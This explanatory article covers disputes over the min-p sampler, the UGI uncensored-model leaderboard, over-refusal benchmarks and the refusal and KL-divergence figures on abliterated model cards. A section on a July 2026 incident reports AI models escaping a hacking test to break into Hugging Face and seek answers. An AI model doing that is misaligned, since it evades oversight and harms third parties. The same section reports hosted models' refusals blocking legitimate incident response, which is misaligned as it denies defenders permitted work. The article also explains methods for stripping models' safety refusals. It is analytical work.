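Nguyen, Baker and colleagues published their paper in July 2024. It credits Baker with the original idea and with sharing it among hobbyists, so Baker is presumably kalomaze. The paper added benchmark scores, human ratings and an LLM judge's verdicts to the forum's impressions, and cited min-p's popularity. Nguyen and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where it was the 18th highest-scoring submission.

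### What the human ratings showed

In the first human study, 54 people rated the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B on a scale from 1 to 10. Everyone read the same three stories for each setting, so the ratings measure those stories well but might not hold for other stories. The paper reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p and that the difference was statistically significant.

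*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the published data and found that the min-p paper had left out a third of the ratings, those for plain sampling without truncation. The original analysis had also pooled every setting into one test, including those with top-p at 0.1. At that value top-p usually keeps a single token, and its stories scored only about 2 for diversity.

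Schaeffer and colleagues dropped those settings and ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. Only one of those results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests by making the threshold for significance 12 times stricter. They concluded that min-p had not outperformed the alternatives.

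The data do slightly favour min-p. It had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and five of the differences were significant, when chance would produce 0.6 on average if there were no real difference. The tests are not independent, because they share raters and stories, but the ratings are compatible with an advantage of less than a point. They don't show that readers clearly preferred min-p. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, more participants named plain sampling as their favourite than min-p in their written comments.

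Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study. They explained that their software had applied the temperature after truncation, which weakens a truncation sampler's effect, and they now applied it first. They also used complete stories and told participants to penalise incoherence. These were the average quality ratings:

| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
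| 1 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p clearly holds up better at high temperatures. But the order of operations cannot fully explain the change from the first study. The score for plain sampling at temperature 3 fell from about 6.8 to 1.0, and the order doesn't affect plain sampling because it discards no tokens.

People raise the temperature to get more varied writing, but it is doubtful that this worked with min-p. With a fraction of 0.1, min-p's diversity rating rose only from 6.97 at temperature 1 to 7.10 at temperature 2, well within the margin of error. With a fraction of 0.05, *Turning Up the Heat* reports a rise from 6.63 to 7.80, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the raw data, which would be a fall. The abstract of the conference version reports a "clear preference" for min-p. A later version drops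 the word "clear" from the abstract but still gives the rating as 7.80.

### Benchmarks with equal tuning

The two groups also disagreed about how to compare benchmark scores. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at the same temperature, because users commonly choose a temperature and stick with it. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B got 18.4% right with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, 36.1% to 35.2%. With their usual settings, both samplers did best close to temperature zero, with top-p at 40.0% and min-p at 40.3%. Someone who wanted correct arithmetic would use a low temperature, where the choice of sampler hardly matters.

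Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared the best score each sampler could reach in the same number of attempts. They tested nine models, each before and after chat training, at 31 temperatures and with six settings for each truncation sampler. The tests took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. For each sampler, they then drew up to 100 combinations at random, recorded the best score, and averaged that score over 150 repetitions. This removes the advantage a method gets when its supporters try more versions of it, which is the same advantage a merge has when someone picks it from a hundred.

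Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. The min-p authors objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models, though Schaeffer's group had copied it from the authors' own notebook. With the standard format, the results barely changed, except that min-p did better on two Gemma models. The recheck had begun with a Stanford student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show.

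The LLM judge's results had a similar weakness. GPT-4 Turbo compared creative writing from each sampler with writing from plain sampling at temperature 1, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. The paper originally reported 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each sampler had a second score from another setting, 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p, so the paper had reported min-p's higher score and top-p's lower one. Nguyen and colleagues have since reported top-p's higher score. All four scores are well within the margin of error of about 3.7 points.

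Min-p's best result was 56.54% at temperature 1.5, but in the full table, a repeat of the same setting with a different random seed scored 52.86%. Min-p had about twice as many settings in this test as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling, so it had more chances to get a high score by luck.

### Later tests

Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) measured how rising temperature affected 13 open-weight models on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, and compared samplers on ten of them. Six of the 13 lost between 17 and 38 points on the knowledge questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because they rambled until they reached the length limit or never gave an answer. On the fragile models that La Rosa ran with truncation, every truncation sampler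 raised accuracy at 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

Most programs and companies set a default temperature between 0.6 and 1.0. In that range, truncation did not improve on plain sampling for the models that kept their accuracy. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, had already begun to fail at 1.0, and there min-p raised its accuracy by about 11 points. La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, so he could not rule out a gain of up to nine points on the more robust models. When he truncated before applying the temperature, as llama.cpp does by default, accuracy changed by at most four points at ordinary temperatures.

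Small differences between samplers are also very hard to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, estimate that an ordinary comparison with one answer per question needs roughly 15,000 to 24,000 questions to detect a one-point difference, far more than GSM8K contains. They reduced the number by making two samplers share the same random draws until one rejects a token that the other accepts. With this method and eight answers per question, GSM8K is large enough. A hobbyist who compares a handful of replies can notice a collapse into gibberish, but not a one-point gain.

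These tests used questions with a single right answer, whereas hobbyists mostly recommended min-p for fiction. There is less evidence on open-ended replies, but it is similar. In *Beyond Truncation* (2026), an LLM judge gave replies an average score of 6.86 with min-p and 6.34 with top-p across three models and three temperatures. On one model the scores never differed by more than 0.05, while on another min-p's lead grew from 0.4 to 2.2 as the temperature rose.

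The evidence for newer samplers is no stronger. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports 200 human comparisons between its method and another recent one. People preferred the new method 75 times and the other 67 times, with 58 ties, a gap that chance alone would often produce.

### What popularity can show

The min-p paper that ICLR's reviewers read claimed that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used the method, with a combined 1.1 million stars, the site's equivalent of likes. One reviewer called the number of repositories "very impressive", and another considered adoption more important than benchmark results. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. The min-p paper's first author had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also returned much unrelated code, and the paper's authors withdrew both figures.

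Nguyen and colleagues replaced their earlier evidence of popularity with a list of well-known programs that include min-p and have a combined total of about 668,000 GitHub stars. Schaeffer and colleagues had compared an earlier version of this argument to an author taking credit for a whole library because it holds their book. A narrower search by Nguyen and colleagues found more than 13,000 code files that mention min-p alongside other sampling settings. This is better evidence of use, though some of those files may only pass the min-p setting on to other software.

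Even an exact count of users would be weak evidence of what they prefer. llama.cpp still applies min-p by default, together with top-p and another truncation sampler, so many people use all three without having chosen any. Developers also add options because rival programs have them, as the request to OpenAI illustrates.

Min-p's wide use shows that it is convenient. It takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time, and its one setting is easy to explain. It probably does no obvious damage at its default setting, since thousands of users would have noticed worse output and complained. But its popularity cannot show that it beats a well-tuned top-p, because few users have compared the two blind, each at its best settings.

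Users may also fail to report a fault that doesn't bother them. Nguyen and colleagues mention that high temperatures might help people bypass a model's safety training. They knew of no such cases, but neither their tests nor Schaeffer's counted refusals.

Popularity could still reflect a benefit that the tests missed. Hobbyists use min-p in long, interactive stories, where they can reject a reply and ask for another, while the people in both human studies read finished text. The developers of a role-play program could test this with little effort by switching samplers at random and recording how often users ask for a new reply.

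## The Uncensored General Intelligence leaderboard

The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard helps people choose between hundreds of uncensored models by putting the same questions to each. It covers open and closed models, and scores them on how much controversial information they contain and will provide. One person, known as DontPlanToEnd, built the test and publishes the results on Hugging Face. The file history of DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* suggests that it began around March 2024. It was still getting updates in 2026, when about 1,800 users had liked it.

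### What the scores measure

The first version had about 65 questions and tasks on five subjects that models often refuse to discuss: disreputable activities, internet culture from the professional to the deviant, statistics on uncomfortable topics, offensive stories and jokes, and political or social controversies. The main score, called UGI, was the average of the five subject scores. To get credit for a factual question, a model had to be willing to answer it and get it right.

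W/10, a separate willingness score, used only the questions that best showed how far a user could push a model before it refused, ignored its instructions or added an ethical disclaimer. I/10, a third score meant to measure intelligence, used the questions on which larger models tended to do best. When a user asked for a ranking by the average of all three scores, DontPlanToEnd explained to Hampetiudo in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10* that W/10 and I/10 already used subsets of the UGI questions, so an average would count some questions twice.

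Two of the tasks also had their own rankings. In one, each model wrote a short story, which DontPlanToEnd rated from 0 to 1. DontPlanToEnd then trained a small statistical model to predict those ratings from 13 measurements of the wording. In the other, each model used one person's ratings of about 300 anime series to predict how that person would rate others.

### Two models with the same total

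A single total score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that lacks the knowledge. On a test of 60 sensitive factual questions, for example, two models could get the same score even if one refused the questions it missed and the other answered them incorrectly.

| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

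The total is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the share of its answers that are right. For A this is 0.5 × 1, and for B it is 1 × 0.5. A modifier might get many more right answers from A by reducing its refusals, but B already answers every question. B is also the worse choice for someone who can't check the answers, because half of them are wrong.

A and B could even be the same model before and after a modification. If an edit removed every refusal but damaged the model's knowledge, the total might stay the same, and someone looking only at the total would conclude that the edit had done nothing.

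In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a thread that DontPlanToEnd started in late 2024, a user called AphidHf proposed separating refusals from wrong answers and calculating intelligence only from the questions a model had answered. AphidHf noted that this calculation would need a margin of error, because a chatbot that refused 62 of 65 questions and got the other three right would score 100%. AphidHf also objected to I/10, arguing that choosing questions because large models do well on them produces a measure of size, and that some large models are not very clever.

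Another hobbyist's *UGI Index* puts the scores back together. It uses a later version of the leaderboard, which has separate scores for "natural intelligence" (NatInt) and writing:

index = (3 × UGI + 2 × NatInt + Writing) × W/10

Multiplying by willingness gives it a lot of influence. A knowledgeable but less willing model with scores of 50, 60 and 50 and a willingness of 4 has an index of 320 × 4 = 1,280. A less knowledgeable but more obedient model with scores of 30, 20 and 30 and a willingness of 10 ranks higher, with 160 × 10 = 1,600. UGI already depends on willingness, so the index counts it twice. This may be intentional, since the index's creator calls it a personal rule of thumb and wants top models to be obedient, but a user who cares more about correct answers would need a different formula.

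### The plans for a new version

For most of 2024, DontPlanToEnd typed the test questions into each model by hand. When razvanab asked about the date of the last update, in *Last Update*, DontPlanToEnd replied that there had been little time for testing and that automation might come over the winter. The late-2024 thread describes the plans in detail.

Automation would allow more questions, but a program has to be able to recognise a correct answer. DontPlanToEnd planned either to have models answer in a fixed format or to search their replies for the correct answer. DontPlanToEnd also planned to drop multiple-choice questions, because models could guess the answers. Guessing also makes a knowledge score depend partly on willingness to answer. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing but always answers gets about a quarter of the marks, while one that refuses gets none.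 AphidHf wanted to keep multiple choice and make refusal one of the options, so that each question could measure both knowledge and willingness. DontPlanToEnd agreed that this would be useful for W/10.

The system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before the user's message, was harder to settle. The first version of the test used one that told the model to answer everything, because DontPlanToEnd did not want to penalise models for not doing something nobody had asked them to do. But a few models objected to the instruction and refused more often. The results also might not apply to users who write their own system prompts or use none. Running every question with and without the instruction would have meant halving the number of questions. DontPlanToEnd therefore leaned towards calculating the main score without it and reporting willingness both with and without it, to be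 sure of "evaluating the model, not the system prompt".

DontPlanToEnd had tested 4-bit copies of open models because most people ran those. This put open models at a slight disadvantage against closed ones, which ran at full quality. One participant posted scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights: 64.64 at 4 bits, 65.06 at 6 bits and 65.23 at 8 bits. DontPlanToEnd had intended to switch to 8 bits, but concluded that 6 bits was the best compromise.

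The new version appeared by early February 2025. In *The new leader is fantastic!*, SicariusSicariiStuff praised its new test of models' political leanings. Another user was pleased that the models they enjoyed most ranked very high. This is weak evidence that the ranking was accurate, since people tend to trust a test that agrees with them, but it suggests that the scores were somewhat related to what users noticed.

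### How precise is a willingness score?

AphidHf noticed that all the W/10 scores were multiples of 10/11 and inferred that they came from only 11 questions. With so few questions, the difference between neighbouring scores means little. A model that complies with 90% of such requests has a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of passing all 11 and scoring 10.

AphidHf recommended publishing a Wilson interval, a range of long-run rates that fit the result. If a model passes a share p of n questions, the range is

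(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 11 passes out of 11, this gives a range from 74% to 100%. For 10 out of 11, a score of 9.1, the range is 62% to 98%. The two overlap almost completely.

DontPlanToEnd was puzzled by the suggestion, since every model got the same questions and the settings allowed so little randomness that a model usually gave the same answers when retested. AphidHf replied by asking how likely a model that scored 9.1 would be to score 10 if DontPlanToEnd had written different questions on the same topics. W/10 recorded almost exactly how a model handled those 11 requests, but it was only a rough guide to how the model would handle users' own requests, which was what they wanted to know. One participant in the thread had already found that a model with a perfect score was more censored than one with a lower score. DontPlanToEnd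 agreed that more questions would help.

### The case for secret questions, and its limits

DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions private so that people can't train models on them. Contaminated models and models derived from them had crowded the upper ranks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose questions were public. Secrecy makes contamination much harder, but a modifier can still submit many versions of a model and promote the one that scores best by luck. Anyone who tests a closed model also has to send the questions to the company that runs it.

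Outsiders, however, have to take nearly everything on trust. They can't see whether a question has a correct answer, whether it is harmless or dangerous, or whether the maintainer graded the answers consistently. AphidHf remarked that people normally use repeatable settings so that others can repeat the test, which is impossible here. The story ratings depended on one person's taste, which could change. In *Added to the UGI leaderboard*, async0x42 reported that a new model had a slightly higher UGI score than its predecessor but a lower writing rating, and wondered whether the maintainer's preferences had shifted. The model's creator thought this was possible, but neither could check by having someone else grade the two stories.

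The maintainer could make the private test easier to trust without publishing the current questions, either by letting a second person grade a sample of replies or by releasing old questions once new ones replace them. For now, the leaderboard is useful for choosing which models to try, but it is weak evidence for a claim about any one of them.

### Academic tests and SpeechMap

Academic researchers have mostly published their questions. XSTest (Röttger et al., August 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., May 2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts of the same kind, which language models generated. SORRY-Bench (Xie et al., June 2024) measures how often models comply with unsafe requests.

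SpeechMap, a volunteer project that began in 2025, asks models to write contentious speech, such as criticism of governments, satire and controversial moral arguments. It publishes all its data and code and tracks how labs' models change over time.

| Test | Began | What it asks | Who or what grades the replies | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | August 2023 | 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts | People, in the original study | Public |
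| UGI | About March 2024 | About 65 sensitive questions and tasks, at first | The maintainer, at first | Private |
| OR-Bench | May 2024 | About 80,000 harmless prompts and a smaller toxic set | Keyword matching or an LLM judge | Public |
| SORRY-Bench | June 2024 | 450 unsafe requests on 45 topics, at first | A small LLM judge trained on human labels | Public |
| SpeechMap | 2025 | About 2,100 requests per model for contentious speech | An LLM judge | Public |

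UGI is the only one of the five that checks whether answers to sensitive questions are correct. The others would count a confident but false answer as compliance. But XSTest and OR-Bench can separate unnecessary refusals from justified ones, which UGI's scores cannot. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, which covers a small subset of the test, a model earns a point for answering a harmless prompt or refusing a toxic one, so a model that answers everything fails the toxic half of the test.

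Publishing the data also lets other people find mistakes. An outside group regraded SpeechMap's replies with different judges and showed how much the results depended on which judge was used. When SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with a cheaper model from xAI, it regraded 569,000 replies from 269 models. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly from full answer to evasive or the reverse. The average share of full answers changed by only 0.14 percentage points, but one model's share rose by more than ten points and another's fell by eight. Both judges came from companies whose models SpeechMap ranks. SpeechMap kept the old labels, so anyone can check whether a judge favoured its own company's models, which outsiders can't do with UGI.

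At least one lab has acted on SpeechMap's results. After a new xAI model scored about 78%, well below the company's usual 90% or more, xAI changed the model's system prompt and asked for a retest. The two versions of the model then scored 94.1% and 97.9%. SpeechMap called this its first major success. The change made the model answer more of SpeechMap's questions, but those questions are public, so the retest can't show how far the improvement extends to other questions.

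More established bodies have since taken up the subject. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models would criticise politicians and governments. Some models refused curtly, while others cited law, policy or safety. The board warned that a refusal built into a widely used model affects every product that relies on the model, often without users knowing.

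### Who measured over-refusal first

On the public record, academic researchers were the first to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Hobbyists such as Hartford were complaining about over-refusal by May 2023, but they published single examples rather than rates. XSTest provided a fixed set of harmless prompts and a count of refusals three months later, about seven months before the UGI leaderboard began. An earlier count may survive in a forum or private chat, but none is well known.

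A lab would want its model to refuse many of UGI's questions, so a low willingness score isn't proof of over-refusal. SpeechMap comes closer to measuring over-refusal because most of its requests are for lawful speech, but it started almost two years after XSTest.

### What over-refusal cost in July 2026

The best-documented case of a refusal hindering legitimate work involves Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines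 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company during the analysis.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). His company's business depends on open models, but it was more restrained in its own disclosure, saying the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

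The incident shows that refusals can obstruct urgent, legitimate work. It doesn't show how much time the defenders lost, or that they needed an uncensored model, since the model Hugging Face named was the ordinary release of GLM-5.2. XSTest wouldn't have predicted the problem, because its harmless prompts are harmless whoever sends them, while an attack log can be dangerous or useful depending on who is asking and why.

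### What a willingness score leaves out

The attackers in the same incident were AI models whose refusals had been reduced. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test of its own models' hacking skills, the models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A test that gives points for complying with hacking requests would have given them to these models as well as to the one that helped the defenders.

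In the UGI total, a point for an accurate but uncomfortable statistic looks the same as a point for information that helps someone commit a crime. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) also measured willingness, but it tested whether models would promote things like radicalisation, so the best possible score was zero. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic" because they offer advanced abilities to anyone, regardless of intent.

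*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the upper limit of the harm it could do, from its willingness to cooperate, which determines how much of that harm it will do. UGI rises with both, so the top-ranked model that a novelist or security tester would pick could also be the one that most worries a counter-terrorism analyst.

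Separate scores for harmless and harmful requests would resolve much of this, but not cases like the attack log, where the requests differ only in who sends them. A hosted service can at least check who sent a request. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, argued on the website of the training institute SANS that an exception process is no substitute for an open-weight model that a security team has tested beforehand. But whoever releases an open-weight model cannot check who runs it, so removing its refusals for defenders removes them for everyone.

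## Refusal counts and KL divergence on model cards

The UGI leaderboard's questions are private, so modifiers can't use them to test their own work. The cards of abliterated models usually give two numbers that anyone can calculate at home. The first is how many of 100 harmful prompts the model still refuses, according to keyword matching. The second is the model's KL divergence from the original on the first token of replies to harmless prompts. Readers take a low refusal count as evidence that the edit worked, and a low KL divergence as evidence that it did little other damage. One card reports 0 refusals out of 100 and a KL divergence of 0.054.

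### The refusal count

The refusal count came from academic research. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the work that abliteration builds on, Arditi and colleagues tested their edit on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", a method from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. They also gave each reply a separate safety score. The two measures can disagree because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still give no help. Neither the refusal count nor the KL divergence on model cards can replace that safety score.

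A hundred prompts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) includes 95% ranges for counts like these. The range is 10.1% to 24.4% for a model that refused 16 of 100 prompts and 17.5% to 34.3% for one that refused 25, so the two overlap. A model that refused none could still have a long-run refusal rate of up to 3.7%.

### How KL divergence works

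If P is the original model's set of probabilities for the next token and Q is the modified model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p·ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over every possible token. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the modified model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027

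Identical predictions give zero, and there is no upper limit. The order matters slightly, since swapping P and Q here gives 0.029.

In this example a tenth of the probability moved from one token to another. Pinsker's inequality limits the share that moves to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.1 allows at most 22%. But the figure on a card is an average over many prompts. An average of 0.054 over 100 prompts could mean that the predictions changed slightly on every prompt, or that they didn't change on 98 and had a divergence of 2.7 on each of the other two. If the original model gave one first token a probability of 100% on those two prompts, the modified model would give that token only 7%.

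A first-token measure also misses everything that comes later. If asked for a short program, both models might begin with "Here", and the divergence would be close to zero even if the modified model's code no longer ran. Opposite replies can start with the same token, as "I cannot" and "I recommend" do. The divergence can also go up when the modified model improves, for example by answering a harmless question that the original wrongly refused, which is a change many modifiers want.

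### From quantised models to abliterated ones

Well before KL divergence appeared on the cards of abliterated models, hobbyists were using it to measure how much quantisation had changed a model. Perplexity can hide such changes. If the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 in two places, and the quantised copy gives it 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, both models have a perplexity of 2.5. KL divergence is never negative, so changes in different places can't cancel out.

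On 2 January 2024, Ttl (2024) published a short script that saved an original model's predictions on a text and compared a quantised copy's predictions with them. Kawrakow helped add the same calculation to llama.cpp in *KL-divergence (#5076)*. That July, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that quantisation changed the log probabilities of individual tokens much as random noise would, raising some and lowering others, which leaves perplexity almost unchanged. It argued that people who compress models should also report KL divergence. Hobbyists had begun using the measure, which dates from 1951, for this purpose about six months earlier.

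The practice spread slowly. In the Hugging Face thread *KL Divergence as Performance Metric*, from around August 2025, a user asked a maker of quantised models to publish KL divergence as well as perplexity. The maker replied that one of the model pages already had some KL divergence figures.

People who test quantised models usually measure KL divergence over long texts. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, from localbench, uses about 250,000 tokens in six categories, including programming, science and non-Latin scripts, because the result depends on the text. A first-token measure on 100 prompts uses only 100 tokens. *Divergent Token Metrics*, a 2024 paper on compression, instead measures where the text a compressed model generates departs from the original model's.

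Even over long texts, KL divergence doesn't reveal whether a model has become better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) explains why with a simple formula. If v of a test's N answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, and a share f of those changes are improvements, then

new score = original score + v(2f − 1)/N

According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), research on quantised models has found that KL divergence tracks how much a model's results change, but not whether they get better or worse. For example, quantisation might change 60 results for a model that originally got 700 of 1,000 questions right. The score stays at 70% if 30 results improve and 30 get worse, but falls to 66% if 10 improve and 50 get worse.

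Very small KL divergences can also be rounding errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) describes a 16-bit calculation that gave exactly zero for two different 8-bit models. For divergences between 0.1 and 1, the methods that worked at all agreed to within 0.1%.

Weidmann's program for removing refusals did much to make the refusal count and the first-token KL divergence a standard pair on model cards. It tries many versions of an edit and scores each one on both. To count refusals, it takes the model's replies to 100 harmful prompts and searches the first 100 tokens of each for any of 33 phrases. It averages the first-token KL divergence over 100 harmless prompts. Both measures are quick to calculate, and neither needs a second model as a judge. The program is popular, and anyone who uses it has both numbers ready for the model card.

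But the program also chooses the edit that does best on these numbers, so they are a poor independent check. Some of the chosen edit's low refusal count will be luck, as with the best of a hundred merges. The search also favours edits that remove the 33 phrases from the model's replies, whether or not the model has stopped refusing.

### Keyword matching and human judgement

Researchers usually check a refusal detector by comparing its labels with people's. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two careless labellers who call almost everything a refusal will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

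κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label. As *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) explains in a study of refusals, 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) provides a good example. Its human labellers found 94 refusals among 200 replies from 32 models. Keyword matching caught 53 of them, missed 41 and wrongly flagged four other replies, so it agreed with people on 155 of the 200, or 77.5%. It labelled 28.5% of the replies refusals and people labelled 47%, which gives a chance agreement of

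0.285 × 0.47 + 0.715 × 0.53 ≈ 0.513

and a κ of (0.775 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.54. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect language. An LLM judge trained for the task scored 0.80, almost as high as the 0.81 between the two human labellers.

Agreement between automated methods and human labels varies a lot between studies. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), keyword matching had a κ of only 0.37, while the best trained judge reached 0.84. On replies to XSTest's prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found 0.80 for keyword matching and 0.93 for WildGuard, a small model trained to recognise refusals and harmful replies. Its figures cover only replies on which the human labellers agreed, which probably made the task easier.

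κ can also be low for a dull reason. If 98% of replies are answers, chance agreement is already about 96%, and a few disputed cases can bring κ down to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) ran into this with judges of rare misbehaviour by coding agents. The problem matters for abliterated models, because a successful edit leaves few refusals.

An LLM judge is cheap enough to use in a final test. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), ChatGPT judged 2,000 replies for $5.07, or about 25 cents per 100. The judge's instructions also covered softer refusals, such as a reply that offers only general safety advice. At the same rate, judging 100 replies from each of 100 versions of an edit would cost about $25, and it would slow down the search for the best version. It makes sense to use keywords during the search and a judge for the result.

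### How well the two numbers held up

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested both signals on a larger scale. He used Weidmann's program to make 42 modified models from ten originals. For each, he kept the version with the fewest keyword refusals among those with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1. He then gave the models 972 harmful prompts he had excluded from the search and used WildGuard to judge the replies.

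With the program's phrases and its limit of 100 tokens, the keyword refusal rate was on average only 0.5 percentage points above the judge's, although Young had expected keyword matching to undercount refusals. But for a typical model the two rates differed by 7 points, and the keyword rate was too high for some models and too low for others. Someone using these counts to choose between two models could easily pick the wrong one.

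The averages were close because two errors cancelled out. Among replies that ended within the 512-token limit, keyword matching counted 10.4 points fewer refusals than the judge, probably because it missed short refusals with unusual wording. Among replies that reached the limit, it counted 11 points more, because many long replies gave a warning or disclaimer and then answered the question.

Editing the models also made the two methods agree less. When both read the whole reply, κ fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.40 for the modified models in the main part of the study, and raw agreement fell from about 92% to 72%. Lopsided labels can't explain the drop in κ, since the original models' labels were more lopsided. A second LLM judge agreed with WildGuard much more closely, with a κ of 0.82 on the modified models. But two judges can make the same mistakes, and nobody labelled these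 replies by hand, so the study doesn't show which method was right.

The refusal count on a model's card can differ greatly from later results. Young tested what appears to be the model whose card lists 0 refusals and a divergence of 0.054, and WildGuard labelled 26.4% of its replies to the 972 prompts as refusals. The card may have been accurate about its own test, which used different prompts and a different method of counting. But when Young ran the program on the same original model with the same default settings, he got 59 refusals out of 100 in one run and 63 in another.

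A low KL divergence didn't guarantee that a model had kept its abilities. Young gave the models five tests of knowledge, arithmetic, programming and following instructions. Across 56 modified models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between first-token divergence and change in ability. Most of the damage was small. Among the 42 main models, the average change over the five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But two models whose divergence was within the limit of 0.1 lost more on individual programming tests. One of the 42 lost 13 points, and a model in an additional experiment lost 53 on a different test, falling from 92.7% to about 40%.

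A measure that covered whole replies tracked changes in ability better. Young took the original model's answers to 350 harmless prompts and compared the probabilities that the original and modified models gave to each token. The divergence between them had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability, so models that diverged more from the original tended to lose more ability. This measure takes longer to calculate than a first-token value, but it doesn't require a judge or an answer key.

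The study also supports one of the modifiers' main claims, that their edits reduce over-refusal. Refusals on the same 350 harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models. For harmful prompts, fewer refusals didn't always mean more harmful help. In the main part of the study, WildGuard classified 56% of the replies it didn't count as refusals as harmful, and another classifier labeled 75% of them harmful.

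### Are newer models harder to edit?

Young mainly wanted to test Weidmann's claim that older abliteration methods work well on older models but are "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Weidmann had developed a newer method that he said did better. If he was right, the older methods should leave more refusals in a newer model than in its predecessor, and his method should not.

Young compared an earlier and a later release from four families of models, and added a pair of smaller Qwen models. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate changed from the earlier release to the later one.

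| Pair | Before editing | After older methods (average) | After newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Only the OLMo pair clearly fits Weidmann's account. The two original models refused about equally often, but the older methods left far more refusals in the later model, while the newer method did not. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer method seemed to have the most trouble with the later model. In the Mistral pair, the later model refused more before editing but not afterwards. Someone who tested only one pair could have confidently drawn a conclusion that the next pair contradicted.

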